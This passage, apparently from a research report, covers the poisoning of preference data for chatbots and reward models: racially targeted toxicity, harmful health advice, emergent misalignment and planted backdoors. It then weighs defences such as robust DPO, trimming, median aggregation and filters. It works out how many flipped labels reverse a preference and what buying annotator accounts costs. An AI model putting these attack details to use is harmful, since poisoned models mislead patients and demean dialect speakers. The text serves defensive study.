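| 4,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0.80 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 0.1% | 1.01 | 0.04 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 1% | 7.99 | 1.79 | 3.42 | 1.21 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 5% | 23.84 | 11.50 | 35.07 | 4.47 |
| 15,000 | 50 | 0.33% | 0.96 | 0.61 | 16.58 | 0.35 |
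| 15,000 | 100 | 0.66% | 4.36 | 0.56 | 1.45 | 0.49 |
| 15,000 | 200 | 1.31% | 66.10 | 7.40 | 2.43 | 1.82 |

Large doses could clearly make these models more toxic. Replies to AAVE were more toxic than replies to standard English in every row, including those for the clean models, so poisoning widened a gap that already existed.

The other results are hard to explain. At four of the six poison rates, the 3-billion-parameter model was less toxic towards AAVE speakers than it had been without any poison. In that model, 200 poisoned examples had a large effect among 4,000 clean ones and almost none among 15,000. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the same 200 had a much larger effect among 15,000 clean examples than among 4,000. Neither the number of poisoned examples nor their share explains both results, and the scores have no margins of error.

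Abbas and colleagues draw firmer conclusions than these numbers support. They write that minimal exposure significantly increases toxicity, that standard English is comparatively unaffected and that larger models amplify the effect. But four poisoned examples barely changed the smaller Llama model's score and lowered the larger one's. The smaller model's toxicity in standard English rose from 0.30 to 11.50 at the 5% rate, and the smaller model also has the highest score in the table. The Mistral-7B results support these conclusions better, since the model's score for AAVE rose from about 1 to 5.5 with four poisoned examples and to about 20 with 200 in the larger dataset.

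They also asked GPT-4o to look for the ten stereotypes in the answers. It found them in 72% of the 3-billion-parameter model's replies to AAVE at the 5% poison rate. For Mistral-7B, it found them in 36% of replies with either four or 200 poisoned examples, but the published results include no clean version of that model for comparison. The instructions listed the stereotypes and asked GPT-4o to select any that applied, which may have made it more likely to find some.

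Poisoned models also produced racist slurs that were not in the poisoned examples when given prompts that the clean models refused. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the attack weakened the models' safeguards and exposed prejudices learned in pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning may explain part of this, because they describe the clean models as pretrained. They also cite earlier work in which training on harmless data removed safeguards.

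It is unknown whether preference data would have the same effect. An attacker could use pairs in which the prompt is in AAVE and the preferred answer contains a stereotype. But a model trained on these pairs with DPO might learn to rank such answers first and still seldom write them.

Hate speech can hurt the people who read it even if they don't believe it. A model that associates a dialect with crime or stupidity could also do harm without saying anything hateful, for example if a company used it to screen job applicants. Abbas and colleagues didn't test effects on readers or uses such as hiring, so their study doesn't show whether poisoning leads to these harms.

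People often cite Tay as the historical example of users corrupting a chatbot. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after users had got it to post racist and antisemitic messages. Some of those posts came from a feature that repeated whatever a user told it to say. Microsoft said a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability, which it did not describe in detail. The incident differs from preference poisoning because it involved neither comparisons between pairs of answers nor a reward model. Tay also posted in public, so anyone could see the damage within hours, whereas people talk to today's chatbots in private.

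The main reason to doubt that poisoned preferences would spread hate speech is that it is easy to notice, as Tay's quick removal suggests. Developers test for it and filter it, users recognise it immediately, and a screenshot can embarrass a company within minutes. An attacker who got open racism into a major chatbot would probably not keep it there for long. These defences work less well against a polite answer that assumes the user is lazy or uneducated. At a poison rate of 0.33%, the smaller Llama model's replies to AAVE scored only 0.96 on Detoxify, yet Abbas and colleagues report that GPT-4o still found stereotypes in them. A single user would have trouble noticing such a bias because they never see what the chatbot says to people who write differently.

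### Harmful health advice

The best-known evidence on medical poisoning concerns pretraining data. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and colleagues studied the effect of including medical falsehoods in it. *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a later review, cites their work as showing that medical language models are susceptible to data poisoning. Like other results on pretraining data, theirs is little help in estimating how much poisoned preference data an attacker would need.

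Other medical studies are even further from preference data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers planted false medical facts by directly changing 1.1% of a model's weights. They tested the method on 1,025 false facts, and the model still performed well on other biomedical tasks, so a general medical exam might not have revealed the change. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* opens with a hypothetical case in which an insider slips about 250 bad images into the training data of a system that looks for lung cancer.

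Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, ran the closest medical test of preference poisoning. They used 1,000 pairs of answers written by a language model, each with a sound and a harmful answer to the same health question, and marked the harmful one as preferred. The harmful answers were plausible. In some pairs, both answers named the right condition and differed only on whether the patient needed to see a doctor. An annotator without medical training could easily pick the wrong one by mistake.

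They trained two public reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family on these pairs, along with the two chatbots the reward models were built from. They then tested all four on 799 new pairs from eight fields, including medicine, law, personal finance and home safety. The table shows how often each model favoured the harmful answer before and after training.

| Trained on the 1,000 medical pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
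|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0% → 87.6% | 0% → 91.5% |
| Chatbot, DPO | 24.8% → 66.8% | 22.5% → 30.0% |
| Chatbot, SFT on the harmful answers only | 24.8% → 54.2% | 22.5% → 46.3% |

Training on medical pairs alone made the Llama reward model prefer harmful advice in every field. It favoured the harmful answer in 99% of medical test pairs, 97% of legal pairs and 55% of relationship pairs. As a control, Puri and Prakash trained another copy on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was marked as preferred. That copy favoured the harmful answer in 9.5% of test pairs, so most of the change came from the harmful content rather than from narrow training itself.

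RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models, would have shown only mild signs of the poisoning. The poisoned Llama model's score fell from 83.8 to 78.5, still just ahead of the unpoisoned Qwen model. Its score on the safety questions dropped further, from 96.3 to 85.3, but it still answered most of them correctly. The model had learned to prefer plausible bad advice, which the benchmark's safety questions mostly don't seem to test for.

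The attack is less realistic than the results suggest. The developers of the Skywork models had trained them on 26 million curated pairs, and Puri and Prakash then trained them further on poisoned pairs alone. This matches someone who downloads a reward model, corrupts it and passes it on, rather than an annotator who adds 1,000 poisoned labels to millions of others. After the first 160 poisoned pairs, the Llama model still favoured the sound answer in 92% of the test pairs. The risk from a corrupted copy is plausible, because other developers use reward models from this family to train chatbots such as Rufus-Air.

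Puri and Prakash did not go on to train a chatbot with a corrupted reward model, so they describe the risk to other developers as "inferred rather than demonstrated". For the chatbots trained with DPO, they measured only which of two fixed answers each chatbot assigned a higher probability, not how often it gave bad medical advice. So even the closest test does not show whether poisoned medical preferences would make a chatbot give patients harmful advice.

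The chatbots did have to write their own answers to eight open-ended questions unrelated to medicine. These questions test for emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model trained to misbehave in one narrow field to misbehave in others. Between 1.2% and 8% of the replies were misaligned after SFT on the harmful answers, compared with none of the 800 replies after DPO.

Most of the evidence that bad medical advice causes emergent misalignment comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a team at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on 6,000 incorrect answers to health questions. The model then gave malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions, such as how to make money quickly. Training on correct answers had no such effect, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. *Do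 Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that 26.8% of 1,344 replies from another model trained on bad medical advice were misaligned. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) notes that harmless versions of the same kinds of data don't produce comparable misalignment, so extra training alone can't be the cause.

The OpenAI team attributes the spread to the characters a model learns to imitate in pretraining. A model trained to give bad advice can do so by becoming more like a character who would give it, and such a character also behaves badly in other ways. The team found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that corresponded to toxic characters. Strengthening the pattern made an ordinary model misbehave, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better.

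In an experiment more relevant to RLHF, the team trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with an AI grader that rewarded wrong answers on health, law, car maintenance or code. The grader works much like a corrupted reward model, since it gives the model only a score and no bad answers to copy. Misalignment still spread to other subjects in many of these tests. But the researchers instructed the grader to reward wrong answers throughout, while a reward model trained on partly poisoned pairs would probably give a weaker and less consistent signal.

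Misalignment spreads to other subjects only when much of the data is bad. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed correct and subtly incorrect health answers in a dataset of 6,000, mild misalignment appeared once 1,500 of them, a quarter, were wrong. The pattern associated with toxic characters had already grown stronger when 5% were wrong. Misalignment in other subjects would be a disadvantage for a competitor or saboteur who wants a chatbot to give bad advice about one medicine, because a model that suggests crimes to bored users would attract attention long before anyone checked what it says about the medicine.

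None of these medical experiments showed altered advice to patients, so they did not test whether people would follow it, though Jones and colleagues list medical diagnosis among the things for which people now turn to AI. They also found that people learned to distrust a bad chatbot only when they found out soon afterwards that it had been wrong. This is worrying because people rarely get such quick feedback on health advice. Someone wrongly told that a symptom can wait may recover anyway, or fall ill months later and never connect the two. The length of a chatbot's answers may add to the problem. *Generative AI and health misinformation* points out that chatbots often support false health claims with scientific-sounding explanations, which make the claims seem more plausible.

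The best reason to think that poisoned health advice would do little harm in practice is that developers rarely stop after one round of training, and good data can quickly undo the effects of bad data. The OpenAI team retrained a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, and correct health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5%. The sound medical data available to a major developer also far exceeds the poisoned data any attacker could supply.

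However, the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The researchers suggest that good data from another field mainly suppresses the spread of the misbehaviour. If the same is true of medicine, general training could remove the strange answers that would alert a developer and leave much of the bad medical advice in place. Tests of medical knowledge might not reveal that advice either, since *When Helpfulness Backfires* found that language models complied with requests for medical misinformation even when they had the information needed to recognise the requests as flawed.

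## Training methods that tolerate corrupted preferences

A developer may still be able to train a good model without knowing which preference labels are wrong. If the errors are random and the developer knows how common they are, a simple calculation removes their average effect. Deliberately flipped labels need different methods, and the evidence that those methods work is much weaker.

### Correcting for random errors

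The earlier formula for random errors gives answer A's expected share of the recorded labels, q, from the share p of people who prefer A and the error rate e. Solving it for p gives the correction:

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

In the earlier example with 30% of labels wrong, it turns the recorded 62% back into the true 80%.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, built this correction into DPO's loss. If L is the ordinary loss for a pair as recorded and L′ is the loss with the label reversed, robust DPO uses

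loss = [(1 − e)L − eL′] / (1 − 2e)

Suppose A is the better answer and the chatbot's implied prediction is that 80% of people prefer it. The ordinary loss is then 0.22 for a correct label and 1.61 for a flipped one. At e = 0.3, the robust loss is −0.82 for the correct label and 2.65 for the flipped one. If 70% of labels are correct and 30% are flipped, the robust loss averages 0.22, the same as the ordinary loss for a correct label.

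Robust DPO corrects for flipped labels by giving every label more weight in training. In ordinary DPO, a label's weight lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the chatbot learns to match the label. Robust DPO adds e/(1 − 2e) to that weight, where e is the flip rate. The added weight is 0.75 at e = 0.3, 4.5 at e = 0.45 and 24.5 at e = 0.49. Flipped labels gain as much weight as correct ones, so the correct ones prevail only because there are more of them. As e approaches one half, the two groups nearly cancel out and much of the result depends on chance.

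According to Chowdhury and colleagues, robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels, where e is the error rate. That is about six times as many at an error rate of 30%, 100 times at 45% and 2,500 times at 49%. At 50% the labels are random, and no method can recover the preference from them.

The method did well against the errors it was designed for. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 preference pairs and flipping each label with 40% probability. A sentiment classifier gave the robust model's reviews an average score of 0.99, the same as for DPO on clean labels. Ordinary DPO on the noisy labels scored 0.88. Conservative DPO, an older method that trains on a weighted mix of each label and its reverse, scored 0.83. When they applied the correction to a reward model instead, the score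 after PPO rose from 0.78 to 0.94.

The developer has to supply e. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and checking each on data kept out of training. If an attacker has also corrupted that data, the developer may end up choosing the wrong value.

### Why the correction fails against a chosen target

The 301 targeted flips in the earlier example cut A's share of one topic's labels from 80% to 49.9%, but they make up only 0.3% of the whole dataset. Correcting for a 0.3% flip rate gives A a share of (0.499 − 0.003)/0.994, which is still 49.9%, so the correction does not undo the reversal.

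Knowing the flip rate for that one topic, 30.1%, wouldn't help either. Using it in the formula gives 49.7%. The correction assumes that labels for A and labels for B are equally likely to be flipped. Random errors at that rate would have turned about 60 of the labels for B into labels for A, but the attacker flipped only labels for A.

Rearranging the formula shows that no choice of e can repair the damage:

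p − ½ = (q − ½) / (1 − 2e)

For any error rate e below one half, the correction multiplies the recorded lead by a positive number, so it can enlarge the lead but cannot change which answer is ahead. If an attacker has reduced the recorded preference for A to 44.5%, a developer who corrects for 30% random errors will conclude that only 36% of people prefer A.

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues tested robust DPO and several other defences against deliberately flipped preference labels. They flipped 48,000 of 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a poison rate of 30%, which they describe as a severe stress test. In one attack they chose the pairs at random, and in another they chose those whose flips would affect training most. In a third, targeted attack, they chose flips that together pushed the model in the opposite direction to clean labels.

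The table shows how much each model's choices among 100 candidate answers differed from those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels. Zero means no difference.

| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Largest-effect flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
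| Ordinary DPO with extra penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming with extra penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Robust DPO was the best method against random flips but the worst in the table against both deliberate attacks, even though the researchers gave it the correct flip rate. This is probably because its pulls are stronger. At e = 0.3, the pull of a flipped label never falls below 0.75, so the label keeps pushing the model the wrong way long after its pull would have faded under ordinary DPO.

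### Discarding the most dangerous pairs

Trimming, the main defence that Yang and colleagues propose, assumes an adversary. In the simplified form of DPO they study, the size of the effect of flipping a label depends on how different the two answers are, not on which one the label favours. A developer can therefore rank the pairs by how much harm a flip could do and discard the top K without knowing which labels are false. K must be at least the number of labels the attacker flipped.

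Trimming worked very well against the attack on the largest-effect pairs because it removed every flipped label. The targeted attack also used many pairs with smaller effects, and trimming caught only 42% of its flips. Trimming also discarded tens of thousands of unflipped labels, and the resulting model was slightly worse than one trained with no defence.

An extra penalty on moving the model's weights away from their starting values cut the divergence under the targeted attack from 0.289 to 0.130. Adding trimming lowered it to 0.118. WDPO, a method designed to handle changes in the population whose preferences a model learns, had the lowest divergence, at 0.103. But its divergence was almost the same with no attack, which suggests that it resisted the false labels partly by learning less from all the labels.

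The size of the attack determines whether that drawback is acceptable. Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack at lower rates, using 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets. Each cell gives the divergence for ordinary DPO, then for trimming with the extra penalty. They measured divergence on two candidate answers instead of 100, so the numbers aren't comparable with those above.

| Poison rate | SHP | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
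|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015, 0.030 | 0.015, 0.039 | 0.010, 0.024 |
| 10% | 0.035, 0.034 | 0.034, 0.048 | 0.024, 0.027 |
| 20% | 0.076, 0.038 | 0.083, 0.066 | 0.049, 0.029 |
| 30% | 0.110, 0.039 | 0.120, 0.071 | 0.071, 0.030 |

At 5%, the defence changed the model more than the attack did. Most of the successful attacks on chatbots and reward models described earlier used 5% or less, but they usually had narrower targets, such as one brand or trigger. Such an attack could succeed while hardly affecting an average over ordinary prompts, so these tests don't show whether trimming would stop it.

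Yang and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If an attacker flips any K or fewer of N labels, the average training gradient under trimming differs from the clean one by no more than

(bias from discarding honest pairs) + Kδ / (N − K)

where δ is the largest effect that a flip of any remaining pair could have. If training also stays within a bounded region, this limits how far the final model can end up from the clean one, even if the attacker knows about the defence.

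The guarantee alone gives no reason to trim. It limits the discarding bias only to (Kδ + S)/N, where S is the total effect that flipping the K discarded pairs would have. Without any defence, K flips can shift ordinary DPO's average gradient by at most S/N, which is smaller. Trimming helps only when discarding honest pairs does much less harm than the guarantee allows, as in the test against the largest-effect flips.

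Choosing K is also difficult in practice. In a test with a true poison rate of 20%, Yang and colleagues picked the K that brought the model closest to one trained on clean labels, but a real developer would not have those labels. Only 15 of the 36 values they picked were large enough for the guarantee to apply.

As in the researchers' earlier attack experiments, the models in these tests do not generate text. The main models only learn weights for 384 fixed features of each answer. A preliminary test with a very small neural network gave similar results at a 30% poison rate. The divergence fell from 0.213 to 0.141 with the penalty alone, and to 0.115 with both the penalty and trimming.

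A developer can also calculate whether a particular attack is possible at all. In their earlier paper on attacks, Yang and colleagues prove that K flips can't bring the simplified model exactly to a chosen target if

|g|² > B² (K + μK(K − 1))

Here g is again the honest data's total pull away from the target, B is the largest effect of any single flip, and μ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the effects of the two most similar pairs align. If B is 1, raising μ from 0 to 0.1 increases the largest pull that a hundred flips could cancel from 10 to 33. Two near-duplicate pairs are enough to put μ close to 1, so the test would be of little use on most real datasets unless the developer removed such copies first. The test also rules out only the target the developer thought to check.

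### Defending live feedback

Yang and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, propose a defence for live feedback that also depends on a limit to what the attacker can do. Whenever the learner needs to evaluate a new behaviour, it requests m comparisons with a reference behaviour, and the attacker can change at most C of them. The developer needs to know C in advance, but not the attacker's strategy.

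The attack in their paper makes unwanted behaviours look worthless, so the defence raises every estimate. If a behaviour wins a share w of its comparisons, the learner uses

w + γ(1 − w), where γ = C / (C + m)

If an attacker can change 50 of 1,000 comparisons, γ is about 0.048. A behaviour that people prefer 65% of the time might win only 60% of comparisons after the attack, and the defence raises that estimate to 61.9%. It raises an estimate of 50% to 52.4%. The lowest estimates rise the most, which makes the learner more likely to keep trying behaviours that the attacker may have made look bad.

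According to the paper, this adjustment never changes the order of the behaviours. Like the correction for random errors, it therefore can't restore a preference that the attacker has already reversed. Protection must come mainly from collecting so many comparisons that C false ones can't reverse any important preference.

The guarantee is that, with high probability, the learner ends up with a policy close to the best one if m is at least as large as both of these numbers:

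256 d ln(4d/δ) / (ε₀²α²) and 32C√d / (αε₀)

Here d measures how complicated the possible rewards are, δ is the permitted chance of failure, ε₀ reflects how accurately the learner must know the rewards, and α is the lowest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve. With the settings of the grid simulation, the first number is about 8 trillion verdicts for each new move the learner asks about.

Collecting even more comparisons doesn't raise the share of false ones that the learner can tolerate. The second number implies that C/m can't exceed αε₀/(32√d), which for the grid is about one in 1.6 million. The guarantee wouldn't come close to covering an attacker who controlled one annotator in a thousand.

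In the simulation, the learner made the best move 97.72% of the time, both when it used the defence under attack and when there was no attack. But the attacker could change only about 1.4 million of the 8 trillion verdicts on a move, or one in 5.7 million. A change that small would hardly affect the original algorithm either, and Yang and colleagues don't report how it performs against this weaker attack. The result is therefore consistent with the theory but doesn't show that raising the estimates made any difference.

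### Making dishonest answers unprofitable

Annotators may misreport their preferences to make the chatbot suit their own taste. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask whether a training method can remove this incentive. They call a method strategyproof if no annotator can get a chatbot they like better by misreporting, whatever the other annotators do.

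One of the proofs uses an example with two annotators, which can be put in terms of a chatbot's answers. The first annotator cares only about brevity and the second only about caution. Answer A scores ½ for both qualities, while answer B scores ¾ for brevity and 0 for caution. If both annotators are honest, their total satisfaction is 1 with A and ¾ with B, so a method that maximises the total chooses A. If the first annotator pretends to dislike caution as much as they like brevity, A's apparent total drops to ½ while B's stays at ¾, so the method chooses B. The first annotator's real satisfaction then rises from ½ to ¾, and the second's falls from ½ to 0.

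Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are vulnerable to this kind of manipulation. With one of them, a single dishonest annotator can, in the worst case, make the result almost worthless to the group, however many annotators there are.

They then prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method (one that annotators cannot manipulate) can give the group as little as 1/k of the satisfaction that the best policy would give, or a tenth if there are ten annotators. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. The chosen voter may want something that everyone else dislikes, and the two fixed options may both be bad. The 1/k figure is a worst case, and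 following one annotator would do little harm if they all wanted much the same thing.

To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues settle for a method that leaves annotators little to gain by lying. It estimates how much each annotator values each feature of an answer, then uses the median for each feature. Suppose four annotators give caution a weight of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and a fifth claims −100. The average is −19.4, but the median is 0.7. The method also allows for uncertainty in the estimates by choosing the policy with the best worst-case result.

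This escape requires an extra assumption, which is that the chatbot can vary each feature independently, for example by becoming more cautious without becoming longer. With d features and n labels from each of k annotators, the possible gain from lying then shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). The policy falls short of the best one by at most about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

ignoring constants and a factor for how well the data covers the relevant answers. With the 384 features used in the trimming experiments, it would take 38,400 annotators to bring the first term down to 0.1. The second term grows with k, so each of them would also have to supply a huge number of labels. If every annotator has the same preferences, the first term disappears but the factor of k remains. The method might do much better than this limit in practice, but the paper contains no experiments.

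In the example with 301 flips, counting annotators instead of labels offers some protection. If 200 annotators share the work and the developer pools all their labels, about 75 dishonest annotators can reverse the topic's majority. If each annotator instead gets one vote, decided by the majority of their five labels on the topic, about 118 of the 200 votes still go to A with 75 dishonest annotators. The attacker would need about 94 to reverse the result. This wouldn't stop an intruder who edits the stored labels of many honest annotators.

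Strategyproofness also does not guarantee that an annotator's real wishes are good. A saboteur who wants a chatbot to give dangerous advice can vote for it honestly, and the median limits that vote only while most annotators want something else. One person could also coordinate several accounts, which the definition does not cover because it applies only to one annotator changing their reports at a time.

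Kleine Buening and colleagues cite a different approach, by Debmalya Mandal and others, which assumes that an attacker has altered a certain share of the samples, including the recorded behaviour as well as people's verdicts on it. That assumption fits an attacker who publishes or breaks into a dataset better than it fits a paid annotator.

### Rewards without human labels

Developers can also reduce their exposure to poisoned human labels by using fewer of them. When software checks a mathematical answer or runs a program against tests, there is no preference label to flip, so buying an annotator's account or pressing thumbs-up a few hundred times would achieve nothing in that part of training. Sanderson and colleagues assumed this protection when they left GRPO out of their poisoning experiments and did not test it.

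When training rewards answers that pass an automatic check, an attacker would have to corrupt the problems, the stored solutions, the tests or the checking software instead of the preference labels. A false solution in an answer key makes training reward a wrong answer, much as a flipped label does. A defender can prove that the key is wrong by solving the problem again, but can't do the same for an odd preference, which might be sincere. Annotators lose their influence, but an outside training platform keeps most of its power because it can change the software that assigns the reward.

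Automatic checks also cover only what someone thought to test. A program that gives the right output earns full credit even if it skips a security check, unless a test covers that. In Hillel and colleagues' open-ended tests, poisoning user ratings worked best when the target behaviour was writing insecure code.

Health advice is much harder to check. Software could compare a dose with a trusted table, but it couldn't easily decide whether a person with a cough needs to see a doctor. In some of Puri and Prakash's medical pairs, the sound answer and the harmful one differed only in that decision. Doctors can write detailed criteria for such cases, but the criteria then become a target, and a person or a model still has to apply them.

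AI feedback can deal with questions like these, and it also removes the opportunity for annotators and users to give dishonest feedback. But one model then influences every label, whereas many of the errors made by separate annotators cancel out. An AI judge that slightly favours one medicine may do so every time the medicine comes up. Corrections for random noise can't remove this kind of consistent error, which can arise without an attacker, as Parikh suspects happened with brand recommendations.

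When a model rather than a person judges the new chatbot's answers, that judge becomes the attacker's obvious target. An attacker can tamper with its training data or instructions, or get other developers to download a corrupted copy. Puri and Prakash's poisoned reward models show that a judge can learn to prefer harmful advice. Human labels also still matter, because a judge trained on human preferences can pass on their flaws. The advantage for developers is that they have one model to examine and protect instead of thousands of annotators.

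Tone is the hardest quality to judge with any substitute for human preferences, because whether a reply sounds kind or condescending depends on how people take it, whereas the correctness of a mathematical answer does not. An AI judge can only predict people's reactions, and the developer needs fresh, trustworthy human judgements to check its predictions.

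## Screening data, testing models and legal duties

A developer can also try to keep false labels out of the dataset, and can look for their effects in the finished chatbot before and after its public release.

### Records, repeated labels and limits

The cheapest precaution is to record who supplied each preference pair, when, and under which instructions. A developer who later suspects an account or a contractor can then remove everything it contributed, although the record doesn't identify false labels. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists data poisoning among the risks that set AI apart from other software. As Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025) explains, the code recommends that developers record how they obtained public training data, including the address of each web page and the time they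 copied it.

The code also recommends publishing cryptographic hashes of model components. A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and a developer could make one for a preference dataset too. Changing a single label would change the hash, which would reveal an intruder's edits to the stored file. The hash would not reveal false labels that an annotator gave before it was calculated, or a training platform that flips labels as it reads them without changing the file.

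Repeated labelling works better with more annotators. The table extends the earlier example, in which each honest annotator has an 80% chance of preferring the better answer, and shows how often the majority picks the worse one.

| Annotators per pair | All honest | One always votes for the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 36% |
| 5 | 6% | 18% |
| 7 | 3% | 10% |

Seven annotators, one of them a saboteur, are about as reliable as three honest ones but cost more than twice as much. The developer should also assign pairs to annotators at random, because if annotators can choose their own tasks, an attacker can put several accounts on the same pair. With random assignment and three votes per pair, an attacker who controls 5% of the annotators would hold a majority on only about 0.7% of pairs.

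Checking how often each annotator agrees with the others would miss a careful saboteur. In the earlier example of a topic with 1,000 pairs, each of the 200 annotators labels 500 pairs, about five of which concern the topic. Two honest annotators would agree 68% of the time, while a saboteur who lies only about the topic would agree with an honest annotator 67.5% of the time. Such figures typically vary by two points by chance. Comparing agreement by topic would reveal more, because the saboteurs all disagree with honest annotators on the same topic, although honest disagreement about a controversial topic can look similar.

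Limiting how much each source can contribute forces an attacker to control more accounts. In that example, reversing the topic's majority took about 75 dishonest annotators. The lowest price AlgorithmWatch's reporters heard was $25 per account. At that price, 75 accounts would cost under $2,000 if the sellers delivered them, so such a limit would not deter a company.

Developers should limit each contributor's share of the data within each topic, as well as overall. Nie and colleagues capped each of Meta's AI characters at 3% of the data. Under the same cap, one contributor could supply 30,000 examples to a dataset of a million, including every example about an obscure medicine.

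### Filters

A filter gives each example a suspicion score and removes the highest-scoring ones. In published tests, filters have mostly done poorly against poisoned examples that look plausible, and few of those tests used preference data for chatbots.

*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested filters on preference pairs for an image generator. Two of the filters used a reward model to flag pairs in which the preferred image scored unusually low, either on its own or compared with the rejected one. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of clean pairs, the better of the two caught 8.6% of the poisoned pairs, compared with the 5% that random selection would have caught. Some of the other filters did worse than random selection.

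Filters also failed on supervised fine-tuning data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs that detect unusual text and a language model that rated the quality of each example. Most of the set-ups found no poisoned examples, because the examples looked like ordinary material on the same subject and contained nothing garbled or harmful.

In the BenchDoor study, Wu and colleagues filtered questions by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. They allowed the filter to flag at most 5% of clean questions. It caught 2.8% of the poisoned questions in one multiple-choice dataset and none of those that used a subject as the trigger, because the poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text.

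A second filter in that study ranked examples by how badly the model predicted their answers after training on the poisoned data. Wu and colleagues report its AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned example looks more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5, but this filter scored 0.029 on one task and 0.000 on two others. Poisoned examples almost always looked less suspicious than clean ones, so reversing the ranking would have separated them nearly perfectly. But a developer who doesn't know what the poison looks like can't tell which end of the ranking to remove.

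The best result comes from *TraceGuard* (2026), whose filter found an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples across 19 datasets while wrongly flagging 5.4% of the clean ones. The average covers several kinds of attack and training, so it doesn't show how well the filter would find flipped preference labels.

Suppose a dataset of 100,000 pairs contains 1,000 poisoned ones. A filter with *TraceGuard*'s rates would remove 984 of them along with about 5,350 sound pairs, leaving 16 poisoned pairs. A filter with the rates of the better one in *The Alignment Illusion* would remove 86 poisoned pairs and 4,950 sound ones, lowering the poison rate from 1% to 0.96%. The loss of thousands of sound pairs matters for more than their number, because the unusual ones may record what a minority of people honestly prefer.

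Flipped labels are particularly hard to find, because a filter that flags labels contradicting a reward model's predictions will also flag honest disagreement. If 20% of the honest labels in a dataset of 100,000 pairs go against the majority view, an attacker's 301 flips would be mixed in with about 20,000 honest dissenting labels. *SAFER* (2025) breaks down a reward model's internal activity into separate features to identify the labels that are faulty or have the most influence. An attacker could use the same information to choose which labels to flip.

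Added pairs should be easier to find. Baumgärtner and colleagues consider detection ineffective because their poisoned replies closely resembled the ones people had preferred. However, every pair they added named the attack's target, such as Coca-Cola. These pairs made up about 2,000 of the 46,000 in the poisoned version of HH-RLHF, or 4%, so a simple count of company names would have shown the pattern. Counting names wouldn't reveal an attack that promotes a habit, such as writing insecure code.

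### Separate sources for SFT and the reward model

A developer who can't find the poisoned data may still be able to stop one training stage from reinforcing what another has learned. When Baumgärtner and colleagues tested this idea, as described earlier, a clean reward model chose few of the poisoned chatbots' replies that mentioned the target until most of the replies did.

The paper concludes that developers should use a trusted source for the reward model's data, or at least a different source from the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. It tested this only in simulation, without training a chatbot on the clean model's choices.

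A rough calculation suggests that such training could reduce praise of the target even if it began in most replies. On HH-RLHF, the clean reward model scored praise of the target above the reply people had preferred in 31% of cases. If it scored praise higher equally often when comparing the chatbot's own replies, each round would multiply the odds of praise by 0.31/0.69, or 0.45. Praise that began in 10% of replies would appear in 5% of the chosen ones after one round, and praise that began in 80% would fall to 64%, then 45%, then 27% over three rounds.

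The same calculation gives the opposite result for SHP, where the clean reward model scored praise higher in 62% of cases. The odds of praise would grow by a factor of 1.6 each round, so praise would rise from 10% of replies to about 33% after three rounds. The comparisons were between machine-written praise and human replies, not between two replies from the chatbot, so the calculation could be well off. It still suggests that developers should check which kinds of reply a clean reward model scores highly before relying on it.

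Taking preference data and SFT examples from separate sources offers no protection if the attacker has corrupted both. A single attack could do this, for example if one contractor supplied both datasets or if both contained the same public collection. Many developers link the datasets themselves by reusing preferred replies as SFT examples. Separation also does little to protect DPO, since Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor through the preference pairs alone.

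### Testing the finished model

If a developer suspects one supplier, the most direct test is to train a second chatbot without that supplier's data and compare it with the first. The developer doesn't need to know which labels are false. This is also a safer test than training a model on the suspect data alone, since Clarke and colleagues found that a planted trait can stay hidden until clean data is added.

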